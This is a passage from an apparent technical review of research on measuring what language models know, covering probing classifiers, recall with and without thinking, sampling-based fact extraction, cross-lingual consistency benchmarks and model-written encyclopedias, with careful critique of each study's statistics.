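The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the right example and a wrong answer sampled at temperature 2 as the wrong one. They removed overlaps with the test questions, so the classifier could not have learned the tested facts during training. Any information it used to tell right answers from wrong ones must have come from the model.

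The classifier could have learned something simpler than correctness. Every right answer in its training data matched the name in Wikidata exactly, while answers sampled at temperature 2 probably included some garbled text. The reference answers added to the test also came from Wikidata, so the classifier may have favoured them partly because they looked like proper database entries. Researchers could check this by also adding the reference answer from a different question of the same type and counting how often the classifier ranks it first. A preference for answers the model finds likely would not alone explain the result, because such a classifier would have ranked the never-sampled reference answers near the bottom.

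The classifier could also succeed by picking the most plausible answer. Suppose the question is who married a Norwegian painter born in 1850. If most of the sampled names are English, the classifier could rank a Norwegian name first even if the model has stored nothing about the marriage.

The results are good evidence that the activations contain more information about the right answer than these three external scores capture. They are weaker evidence that the models fully know the facts in the 9%. Even a perfect classifier would not show that the model uses this information when it answers, and a better external score could still exist, such as one based on a different way of asking the model to check its answers.

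The classifier improved accuracy only modestly. When it chose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose to 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for the most common answer. Accuracy would have been 32.0% with the reference answer added to the list, but a real user doesn't have the reference answer.

### Facts that need a hint

Testers can't read the activations of most commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues look for hidden knowledge through questions alone. For each fact, their benchmark, WikiProfile, has two encoding questions that include the preceding Wikipedia text, four knowledge questions that leave it out, and multiple-choice versions of those four. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, all at temperature 1.

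The table divides the encoded facts into those a model knew without thinking, those it knew only with thinking, and those it did not know either way. These columns are percentages of all facts. The last column is the share of the encoded facts the model did not know without thinking that it did know with thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known | Recovered by thinking |
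|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 4% |

The headline range of 95 to 98% encoded leaves out GPT-5.2, which encoded fewer facts than GPT-5 even though it is newer.

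Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that larger Gemma models recall a greater share of the facts they encode. Without thinking, the 1-billion-parameter model recalled 6% of the facts it encoded, the 4-billion model 24% and the 27-billion model 47%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that greater size increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can recall. Recall failures make up a growing share of all facts as the models get larger, mainly because larger models encode many more facts that they could fail to recall.

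The case for a recall problem in the leading models is stronger. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second. Rare facts were almost as likely to be encoded as popular ones, but much harder to recall. Reverse questions, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk, were harder than direct ones for nearly all models, yet in multiple-choice form they were no harder. The models could recognise many of the answers they failed to produce.

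The preceding text may let a model work out the answer instead of remembering it. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test on only 14% of the remaining facts, so the text alone can't reveal many answers. But larger models are better at using clues. Testing a model on facts too recent for its training data would show how often it can pass from the text alone.

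### Passing with five right answers out of eight

WikiProfile samples only eight answers per question, so chance errors add to the effect of its counting rules. Suppose a model answers every question about a fact correctly with the same probability, independently each time, and the grader can judge all eight answers. The model then needs at least five right answers to pass a question. It must pass at least one question out of two for the fact to count as encoded, and four out of four for it to count as known.

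| Chance that one answer is right | Passes one question | Counts as encoded | Counts as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 59% | 2% |
| 60% | 59% | 84% | 12% |
| 70% | 81% | 96% | 42% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.7% | 79% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 100% | 98% |

If the model answers every question correctly 60% of the time, the fact has only a 12% chance of counting as known, although it would always count with unlimited answers. Eight answers are enough for facts that a model nearly always gets right, but many facts it gets right only moderately often will fail by chance.

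GPT-5's results show how much the all-four rule matters. Without thinking, it recalled about 83% of its encoded facts in the direct questions, but only about 65% in both directions. Asking only direct questions would have made the recall problem look much smaller.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the pass mark or the number of answers per question. They repeated the analysis with five other pass marks, the strictest of which required essentially every gradable answer to be right. The exact shares changed, but the leading models still encoded nearly all facts, and more than 10% of facts were known only with thinking. They also repeatedly drew smaller samples from the answers they had collected. With eight answers per question, the share of facts passing a given type of question varied by only about half a percentage point either way.

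That check shows the totals are stable, but different facts could pass each time, just as different Babylonian names appeared in runs of similar size. It also can't detect an error that goes in the same direction every time. A fact answered correctly 60% of the time fails a question 41% of the time, and averaging over thousands of such facts doesn't correct this. The totals are good enough for comparing models, but a list of the facts GPT-5 "knows" would be much less reliable.

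### How much thinking recovers

In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not know without thinking, and only 5 to 20% of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. The comparison is weak for the very best models, though, because they have so few unencoded facts. Gemini-3-Pro has only about 40.

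The recovery figures also lack a baseline from rerunning the test without letting the model think. According to the table above, a fact that the model answers correctly 70% of the time has a 58% chance of failing the test. If it fails, it still has a 42% chance of passing a second run without thinking. Some of the "recovered" facts would probably have passed such a rerun. Unencoded facts usually have a lower chance of a right answer, so a rerun would recover fewer of them too. The figures also count facts gained through thinking without subtracting those lost, which the researchers acknowledge slightly overstates the benefit.

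A separate comparison suggests that thinking improves the answers rather than only making them more varied. More variety alone would raise the chance that at least one of eight answers is right, but not the chance that nearly all eight are. In most of the models trained to think, thinking raised both chances. In three of the Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, it raised the chance of at least one right answer but lowered the chance of getting nearly all eight right. Training to think may explain the difference, but the Gemma models are also smaller and differ in other ways.

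*Thinking to Recall* examines why thinking helps with simple facts at all. Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ tries. If $c$ of $n$ collected answers are right, they estimate it as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

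For example, if two of 100 answers are right, the estimated chance of getting at least one right answer in ten tries is 19%. Thinking raised pass@$k$ for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with more tries, so thinking brought out answers that the models otherwise hardly ever gave. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were few multi-step questions.

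The researchers proposed two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first is that each new token, even a meaningless one, gives the model another round of computation before it must answer. When the repeated "Let me think." from the Pennington example replaced the model's thinking, its accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Ordinary thinking gave 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler accounted for most of the single-answer gain. A single "Let me think." helped less, so merely having thinking turned on does not explain the improvement. More filler helped only up to a point, and on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit declined beyond 2,048 tokens.

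The second mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to reach. The researchers had another model extract the facts from each thinking text and delete any that gave away the answer. They then gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the remaining facts, either in place of its own thinking or in the prompt with thinking off. Both versions clearly beat filler of the same length on pass@$k$, and on EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the list of facts worked as well as full thinking.

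In one example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking first, but answered correctly when given the names of the first nine. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The list may have helped partly by elimination, since it rules out nine wrong answers.

Priming can do harm if the recalled facts are false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking text were correct, against 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers after false facts against the share after correct facts. The slope was 0.86, and it would be 1 if false facts had no effect. But some of the shares came from as few as ten answers, and random error in the shares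 after correct facts lowers the slope even when there is no effect. Averaging the difference between the two shares across questions would be a better test.

Thinking therefore affects what a model appears to know. It raised complete recall in most of the larger models on ElephantBench, but longer reasoning lowered precision in the encyclopedia articles described in a later section.

### Keeping the answers that repeat

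Repeated sampling and thinking are two ways to spend more computation on the same weights, as Albert-Roulhac (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models*, points out. The LM-KBC 2025 challenge allows a comparison of the two. Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues (2025), in *LM-KBC 2025*, describe the task, in which five teams used Qwen3-8B to complete facts such as the countries that border Greece or the capacity of a stadium. The rules prohibited search and further training. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that it finds):

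$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The winning entry, *ReWiSe* (Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq, 2025), sampled 20 answers to each question and kept every item that appeared in a large enough share of them. In their example, four answers about the neighbours of the United States are "Canada, Mexico", "Mexico", "Canada" and "Canada, Panama". A 50% threshold keeps Canada and Mexico. A 25% threshold would add Panama, and a 75% threshold would keep only Canada.

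On the validation set, sampling 20 answers raised the average F1 from 0.180 to 0.390 without reasoning, and from 0.197 to 0.415 with reasoning. Repeated sampling seems to have helped about ten times as much as reasoning. However, nearly nine tenths of the gain without reasoning came from three relations for which an empty answer can be correct: borders, stock exchanges and the city where someone died.

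The challenge gave full precision to an empty answer and full recall when there was nothing to find. *Judge, Generator, Executioner* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025) reports that an empty file submitted to the validation leaderboard scored 0.203, slightly more than the official baseline's 0.200.

The city of death test covered 100 people, each with at most one right answer, so F1 is the share of correct results. Recall minus F1 is the share of people who had no recorded city but for whom the system named one. Without reasoning, voting over 20 answers raised the number of correct results from 7 to 50 and cut the number of people wrongly given a city in this way from 45 to 3. So 42 of the 43 extra correct results came from correctly leaving the answer blank, and one came from naming the right city.

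Even this improvement may not come from the vote. The system left the answer blank for at least 80 people after voting, but for at most seven when it used a single answer. A vote is unlikely to produce that many blanks if single answers are so rarely blank. Perhaps the scoring treated the word "None" in single answers as the name of a city. The gains were much smaller on relations that always have an answer. F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.18 for the areas of places and from 0.03 to 0.08 for stadium capacities.

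The best threshold depended on the relation. Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq used 50% for borders and 30% for stock exchanges, but 5% for the winners of an award. With 20 answers, 5% meant keeping every name that appeared at least once. On the test set, this gave more than twice the baseline's recall for award winners (0.193 against 0.090), but precision fell from 0.240 to 0.054. The entry by He and Razniewski, which came second overall, split the question about each award into narrower ones and filtered the combined results. It achieved similar recall with three times the precision, although the test had only ten awards.

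Clay and colleagues used a stricter rule. They generated 15 or 18 candidates per question, had the model score them, and asked again for those with low scores. When a relation could have several answers, they kept only those that appeared at least twice. Otherwise, they took the most common one. The model then judged the remaining answers again. For stadium capacities, this system had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0. The scoring had counted 82 of the 100 answers as blank, and the other 18 were all wrong. Formatting errors probably caused many of the blanks, but Clay and colleagues also saw that the step that looked for repeats removed many numerical answers.

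Counting identical answers works poorly for numbers. If a model gives an island's area as 13.2, 13.4 and 13.6 square kilometres, no answer appears twice, although all three are close. Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq took the median for areas, which here is 13.4.

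## Asking for the same facts in different languages

A model can answer a question correctly in English and fail in Japanese, even though it uses the same weights for both. In the Babylon runs, changing the language altered yield and overlap far more than changing the temperature did. However, each run used its own set of questions, which makes the languages hard to compare. Parallel questions avoid this problem because the tester asks about the same list of facts in every language.

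KLAR is a set of 2,619 such facts in 17 languages. It leans towards well-known facts, since just over half are about capitals, continents and official languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 open models on it, with three solved examples before every question. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a larger set in 12 languages, with 2,039 test questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. They also used KLAR, which has no answer options.

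The table shows their results for two 7-billion-parameter models as percentages of correct answers. OLMo 2 learned mostly from English text, and Qwen2.5 learned from text in many languages.

| Language | OLMo 2, PolyFact | Qwen2.5, PolyFact | OLMo 2, KLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.6 | 68.6 | 62.9 |
| French | 56.9 | 60.9 | 40.4 |
| Spanish | 56.9 | 57.8 | 22.5 |
| Portuguese | 56.7 | 58.5 | – |
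| German | 56.3 | 60.6 | – |
| Indonesian | 52.1 | 59.2 | – |
| Russian | 36.7 | 48.5 | 20.2 |
| Swahili | 34.1 | 34.7 | – |
| Chinese | 28.0 | 48.6 | 9.8 |
| Japanese | 28.0 | 44.9 | 8.1 |
| Bengali | 26.1 | 33.1 | – |
| Arabic | 25.7 | 39.6 | 7.9 |

OLMo 2 picks the right option in Arabic about as often as it would by guessing. It does better in Swahili than in Chinese, although far more text exists in Chinese. Many names look the same in Swahili and English because both use the Latin alphabet, so the model may recognise an answer without knowing much Swahili.

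### Measuring agreement

Liu and colleagues measure agreement between two languages with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of facts a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in each language, the two sets of correct answers must share at least 20 facts, since there are only 100 in total, and can share up to 60. Agreement can therefore range from 0.2 (20 out of 100) to 1 (60 out of 60) at the same accuracy. If the two sets were independent, they would share about 36 facts out of 84, for a score of 0.43. Two sampled runs in *one* language would also score about 0.43 if every answer had an independent 60% chance of being right, so a low score can occur without a change of language.

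The next table gives averages on KLAR for six of the models. The last column shows the agreement that unrelated sets would produce, which is $p/(2-p)$ for a model with accuracy $p$ in every language.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | Agreement if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
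| OLMo 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Each model's answers agree across languages more than unrelated sets of answers would, at least partly because some facts are easy in any language. But the difference in accuracy alone would account for about 0.4 of the 0.51 difference in agreement between OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 12B, so ranking models by agreement mostly repeats their ranking by accuracy.

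For PolyFact, von Rad and colleagues use two other measures. RankC compares how a model ranks the answer options in two languages, giving more weight to the top of the ranking. It ignores whether the answers are right, so a model that makes the same mistake in both languages scores well. Qwen2.5 scored 62.4 and OLMo 2 scored 57.3. The stricter measure is the share of facts that a model gets right in all 12 languages, which was 5.3% for Qwen2.5 and 1.7% for OLMo 2. This share depends mostly on the languages in which the model does worst. If OLMo 2 answered a question correctly in eight languages and guessed at random in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Bengali, it would get all four guesses right only once in 256 tries.

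Agreement between two languages can be measured in either direction. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and counts how many it also judges correctly in another language. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, define a similar measure for questions about 400 real people and conclude that all their models are highly consistent with English. But their numbers don't fit that definition. Llama 3.2 1B answered 21% of the questions correctly in English and 7.1% in Japanese, so at most about a third of its correct English answers could also be correct in Japanese, yet the paper reports 75.3%. That figure would make sense as the reverse, the share of correct Japanese answers that were also correct in English. If so, only about a quarter of the model's correct English answers were also correct in Japanese.

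All these measures compare single answers. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) instead sampled ten answers per fact at temperature 0.8 and ten at 1.2, then compared the distributions across languages. It found that the answers of four open models were systematically unstable. Such a comparison also needs a rerun baseline.

### Where a fact gets lost

A model can answer a question correctly in English but fail in Japanese for several reasons. It may never have learned the fact from Japanese text, and what it learned from English text may not carry over. It may not connect the Japanese name of a city with the English one. Or it may find the answer internally but produce it in the wrong language.

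Liu and colleagues tested the connection between names by having the models translate the subject and object of each fact between all 136 pairs of languages. The better a model translated names between two languages, the more its answers in those languages agreed, with a correlation above 0.7 for subjects. This could be because a model with poor Greek does badly at everything in Greek, so the researchers also looked at single facts. A model rarely answered correctly in both languages if it could translate neither name.

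The names counted as connected if any one of four translations worked (subject or object, in either direction). By this lenient rule, Gemma 3 12B connected the names for more than 99% of the facts but answered only 64% correctly in both languages. Unconnected names can explain only about 1% of its failures, compared with up to 46% for OLMo 2 1B. A stricter rule would raise both figures.

Their better evidence comes from adding the subject's English name to the question, so that the Japanese word for France has "(France)" after it. This raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 13B from 0.43 to 0.56 and its agreement from 0.39 to 0.55. Gemma 3 12B gained much less, from 0.73 to 0.76 in accuracy. When the researchers replaced the names with Japanese ones, the accuracy of OLMo 2 13B fell to 0.27. Failure to recognise the subject therefore seems to be a large part of the problem for models trained mostly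 on English, though an English name may also lead a model to retrieve other information it learned in English.

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) translated only the subject of each English sentence, for example writing "Paris" in Arabic before "is the capital of". The expected answer stays in English, so any change in the model's predictions must come from the name. Across 52 languages, predictions changed more when the name was in a non-Latin script, and larger models were not much more consistent than smaller ones.

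To study cases where a model finds the right answer but doesn't express it, von Rad and colleagues tracked how highly each layer of OLMo 2 ranked the right word. On one Spanish question, "London" ranked high in the later layers while the Spanish form "Londres" stayed low. This example shows that such failures happen, but not how often. The model's most common failure was incoherent output, such as random numbers or the word "what". When it failed in other ways, it tended to give the right answer in English to questions in Latin-script languages, and a wrong answer in the right language to questions in Chinese or Japanese.

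### Facts written up in one language

None of these tests controls which language a model learned a fact from. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tries to, using questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Annotators checked that each question concerned something particularly relevant to that language. If a model can answer the question in another language, it probably learned the fact in the article's language and transferred it.

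*Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) gives more recent results. The table shows accuracy in languages other than the article's own, and the transfer gap between those languages and the original.

| Model | Accuracy in other languages | Transfer gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 8.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 2.4 |
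| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.8% | 8.4 |

Claude Opus 4.7 fails on more than half of the questions in other languages, but it scores only about 10 points higher in the original language, so it would probably miss most of those facts there too. GPT-OSS-120B has the smallest gap, but it answers so few questions correctly in the original language that its score has little room to fall.

A fact with no French Wikipedia article can still appear in other French text, so the method can't guarantee that a model saw the fact in only one language. Researchers can guarantee this if they train the model themselves.

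### Taking facts out of the Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and code. They continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed information about 500 facts, such as Einstein's death in Princeton. The model then chose among five candidate answers, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The wrong answers were similar to the right one, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

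The transfer score is the model's accuracy in Persian on the facts it got right in English. The last column gives its accuracy in Persian on the facts it got wrong in English.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | Transfer score | Right in Persian, wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without some random sentences | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
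| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| With neutral sentences about the subject instead | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

The main result is the transfer score of 39.9% after the researchers removed every sentence naming the subject. It doesn't mean that 39.9% of the facts carried over. The model with no Persian training scored 26.0% overall and 27.5% on the facts it knew in English, so the extra transfer is 12.4 points. If the model answered the facts that did not carry over at that floor of 27.5%, about 17% carried over, since 17% plus 27.5% of the remaining 83% makes roughly 40%. (Some of its right answers in English were guesses too, so the share among facts it really knew is probably higher.)

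Removing a similar number of words at random, while keeping every sentence about the facts, left accuracy unchanged, so the drop does not come from having less text. Removing only the sentences that contained both subject and object was not enough to remove the facts. The model still scored above the floor on facts it got wrong in English, probably because it had learned them from neighbouring sentences. The choice of wrong candidate answers also affected the transfer score. It was 49.9% when they were chosen at random, because the model can match a Persian name to an Iranian city without any information about the person.

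Removing every mention of a person also removes the Persian spelling of their name. A model trained without Einstein's name in Persian letters might have learned where he died from English text but fail to connect the Persian name to him. Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, and the score fell further. But neutral sentences don't link the Persian name to the English one, so this test can't rule out that the score fell because the model didn't connect the two.

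Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. It was minimal for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and reached 46 to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Facts about Persian subjects hardly transferred, which fits this pattern, since the median subject in that group had only 284 mentions in English.

### Teaching models invented facts

Invented facts cannot have been in a model's earlier training data. Lasik and colleagues made up 400 people with Polish names and gave each a year of birth, a year of death and one of 20 Polish cities. They trained existing models on questions and answers about all 400 people in English and about half of them in a second language too. Then they asked the models about the other half in the second language.

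Llama 3 8B answered 46.8% of questions correctly in French and 46.1% in Italian, but 27.9% in Polish, 26.6% in Chinese and 14.9% in Japanese. When the answer was a year, it scored 37.1% in French and 8.8% in Japanese. The years are the most informative part of the experiment because neither the name nor the answer should need much translation. The researchers chose names that other languages often leave unchanged, and a year uses the same digits. The model still usually failed. However, training on questions and answers may teach a model to link an English wording to an answer more than ordinary text would.

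Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and mixed in 2,048 invented facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. For questions in language $A$, they then fitted

$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

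where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each language. Their score is $100\times\beta_B/\beta_A$, averaged over both directions. It would be 100% if reading a fact in the other language helped as much as reading it in the language of the question.

In a model with 360 million parameters, a mention of a fact in English counted only 0.9% as much towards knowing it in Arabic as a mention in Arabic did, and the same held in reverse, so it took about a hundred mentions in one language to match a single mention in the other. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure reached 5.9%. These values are approximate because the formula assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line, whereas it rises quickly at first and then levels off.

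To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, so the word "dog" had one number in the first copy and another in the second. The transfer score was −2.6%, which amounts to no transfer. When matching tokens shared half of their internal representation, the score rose to 82.7%.

The researchers then replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary while keeping the Arabic word order. This raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%, and doing the same with Russian raised its score from 1.9% to 23.3%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%, so sharing tokens with English helps only if the tokens also share meanings. Separate tokens are clearly a barrier, but most of the gap between Arabic and English remained after that barrier was removed.

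These scores do not contradict the 46.8% for French reported by Lasik and colleagues. The 46.8% is the accuracy that a model already fluent in both languages reached after intensive training, while the 0.9% compares the value of two mentions in a model that was still learning both languages.

### Training for agreement

von Rad and colleagues compared four ways of training a finished model on PolyFact questions. The table gives RankC on PolyFact, and accuracy on KLAR in the seven languages that were also part of the training.

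| Training | OLMo 2, RankC | OLMo 2, KLAR | Qwen2.5, RankC | Qwen2.5, KLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 24.6% | 62.4 | 47.7% |
| Right answers in each language | 56.7 | 25.9% | 65.7 | 50.5% |
| Matching answer probabilities across languages (DCO) | 63.2 | 30.9% | 68.3 | 47.1% |
| Using English answers as a guide (CM-Align) | 58.9 | 36.4% | 63.5 | 53.3% |
| Rewards, with a bonus for being right in all languages (GRPO) | 57.2 | 33.0% | 64.0 | 57.1% |

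DCO raised agreement most, increasing the share of facts that Qwen2.5 got right in all 12 languages from 5.3% to 11.8%. But DCO didn't help Qwen2.5 on KLAR, where the model has to produce an answer without options. The reward method helped most there, mainly by reducing incoherent output, so the gain is weak evidence that languages share more knowledge. On OLMo 2, the same method did not increase RankC, even though the researchers had designed it to improve consistency.

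Other attempts had mixed results. Lasik and colleagues trained models to give translated sentences similar internal representations before teaching them the invented people. Accuracy in Polish rose from 27.5% to 47.7% for Llama 3.2 3B but fell slightly for the 1B version. Ai and colleagues found that training on mixed-language text and aligning words across languages were the most promising methods. When Gaber and colleagues tried similar methods during initial training, mixing languages raised the score only to 2.2% and aligning representations only to 2.5%. Perhaps these methods help a model use connections it already has but do little to create new ones.

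### Translations, spellings and local facts

Some apparent gaps between languages come from flaws in the test. Von Rad and colleagues used another model to check their translated test questions and found defects in 3.9% of them. In 784 Arabic questions across the dataset, "country" had become "municipality". They repaired these errors and dropped 484 further test facts. They also found that always choosing the option that was most often correct on other questions scored 70% without any model. A model could use this strategy in every language and look knowledgeable and consistent. When they replaced the wrong options, the strategy scored only 29%.

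Open answers are even harder to grade. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B averaged 38% across the 17 KLAR languages, while von Rad and colleagues found about 18% for the same model. That difference is as large as many of the gaps between languages. Liu and colleagues accepted any output that contained the expected answer, whereas von Rad and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens and left out facts that overlapped with PolyFact. Ten tokens may be too few for a name in Persian or Greek, which a model trained mostly on English splits into many small pieces, and OLMo 2 scored only 2.9% in Persian. Both groups would mark "London" wrong where the list has "Londres", and could also mark a correct alternative spelling wrong.

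Translating names can also distort tests that use invented facts. Lasik and colleagues found that an older benchmark, CLiKA, sometimes translated several invented places into the same name, or into the name of a real place. On that benchmark, no model they tested got more than 11% of the invented facts right in the second language.

Models sometimes answer questions more accurately in other languages than in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, asked models multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, both in the original language and in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 78.1% of the Korean questions right in Korean and 67.6% in English. All four models in their main test did better in the original language on the Chinese and Korean questions, but two did better in English on the Arabic questions.

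Machine translation may have damaged some questions, but it can't fully explain the lower score in English, because telling Gemini to think in Korean and answer in English raised its score on the same English questions to 69.3%. This small gain suggests that someone who asks only in English will underestimate what the model knows about Korea.

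## Three models write encyclopedias from the same starting point

In the Babylon runs, changing the model altered the extracted names more than anything except changing the language. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) compared models on a much larger scale by having OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 each write an encyclopedia from memory, starting with Vannevar Bush. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles and the others about 120,000 each, so the comparison uses the first 120,000 from each model. Only 7.3% of the subjects in these three sets appeared in all of them, which they interpret as a real difference in knowledge between the models.

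### From a link to a new article

The procedure is recursive extraction with articles instead of triples. For each subject, the model proposes six or seven section headings and then writes an article under them. The prompt asks for 50 to 100 links to people, places, organisations and works if the subject is famous, and 15 to 30 if it is not. A link becomes a new subject if it passes three filters:

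1. A program ignores capitals and punctuation, so that "U.S." and "US" count as one name, and drops names already on the list.
2. The model decides whether the name deserves its own article. "Office of Scientific Research and Development" passes, but "engineer" doesn't.
3. An embedding model looks for similar subjects on the list. If it finds one with a cosine similarity above 0.90, the language model decides whether the two are the same thing.

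GPT-5-mini's articles contained 70.2 million links, of which 1.06 million (1.5%) became new subjects. Most of the others were repeats.

Each model did its own filtering, so its list also depends on how well it follows instructions. In Llama's run, 48% of the names rejected by the second filter failed only because the program could not read the model's verdict. For the other two models, this figure was below 1%.

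The paper gives a temperature of 0 for all runs. But GPT-5-mini seems to accept only a temperature of 1, so its articles may have been sampled at that setting. (There is also some doubt about the DeepSeek model, which is V3-0324 in this paper and V3.2 in a later one about the website.)

### False claims and claims nobody could check

To measure accuracy, Saeed and Razniewski had another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extract up to ten factual claims from an article and compare them with evidence. They searched for the evidence using only the subject's name, so the article could not influence what they found. The model then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. It could label a claim refuted only if the evidence contradicted it, not if the evidence didn't mention it.

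The *true rate* is the share of all claims that the evidence supports. *Precision* leaves out unverifiable claims, so it is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of supported and refuted claims.

In a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's million articles, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims in the articles on those subjects, refuted 1.2%, and neither supported nor refuted 30.5%. If these labels are right, between 68% and 99% of these claims are true.

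Saeed and Razniewski argue that the low true rate comes from thin evidence and not from hallucination, but an unverifiable claim can also be an invention. They accept in *LLMPEDIA* (2026), their paper about the website, that the evidence cannot distinguish the two. One of their examples favours the thin-evidence explanation. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and could not settle the other six, but a search of selected websites supported five of those six.

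The 1.2% is also less certain than it looks. A human checked 99 of the labels, 33 of each kind, and disagreed with four of the 33 "supported" ones. If just one of those four claims was false, and the same proportion (one in 33) held for all claims labeled "supported", the share of false claims would rise by about two percentage points, to more than double the reported figure.

The true rate fell steadily with distance from Vannevar Bush, from 94.0% for subjects one link away to 56.0% for those six links away. Refuted claims never exceeded 2%, while unverifiable ones rose from 4% to 43%. A model's true rate therefore depends on when its run stops. GPT-5-mini scored 78.6% on a sample from its first 120,000 articles, but 68.4% over the whole million articles. It scored 86.0% on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited subjects.

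The next table compares the three models at 120,000 articles. The shared subjects are 1,000 that all three wrote about. The others are separate samples of 1,000 from each model's encyclopedia, and these samples may include a few shared subjects. All figures cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article.

| Model | True rate, shared subjects | True rate, own subjects | Precision, shared subjects | Precision, own subjects |
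|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 64.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |

The comparison is fairer on subjects that all the models wrote about, but most of the gap between GPT-5-mini and Llama on those subjects still comes from claims nobody could check. A model that includes many obscure details in its articles will get a lower true rate even if every detail is correct.

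### Does 7.3% mean the models know different things?

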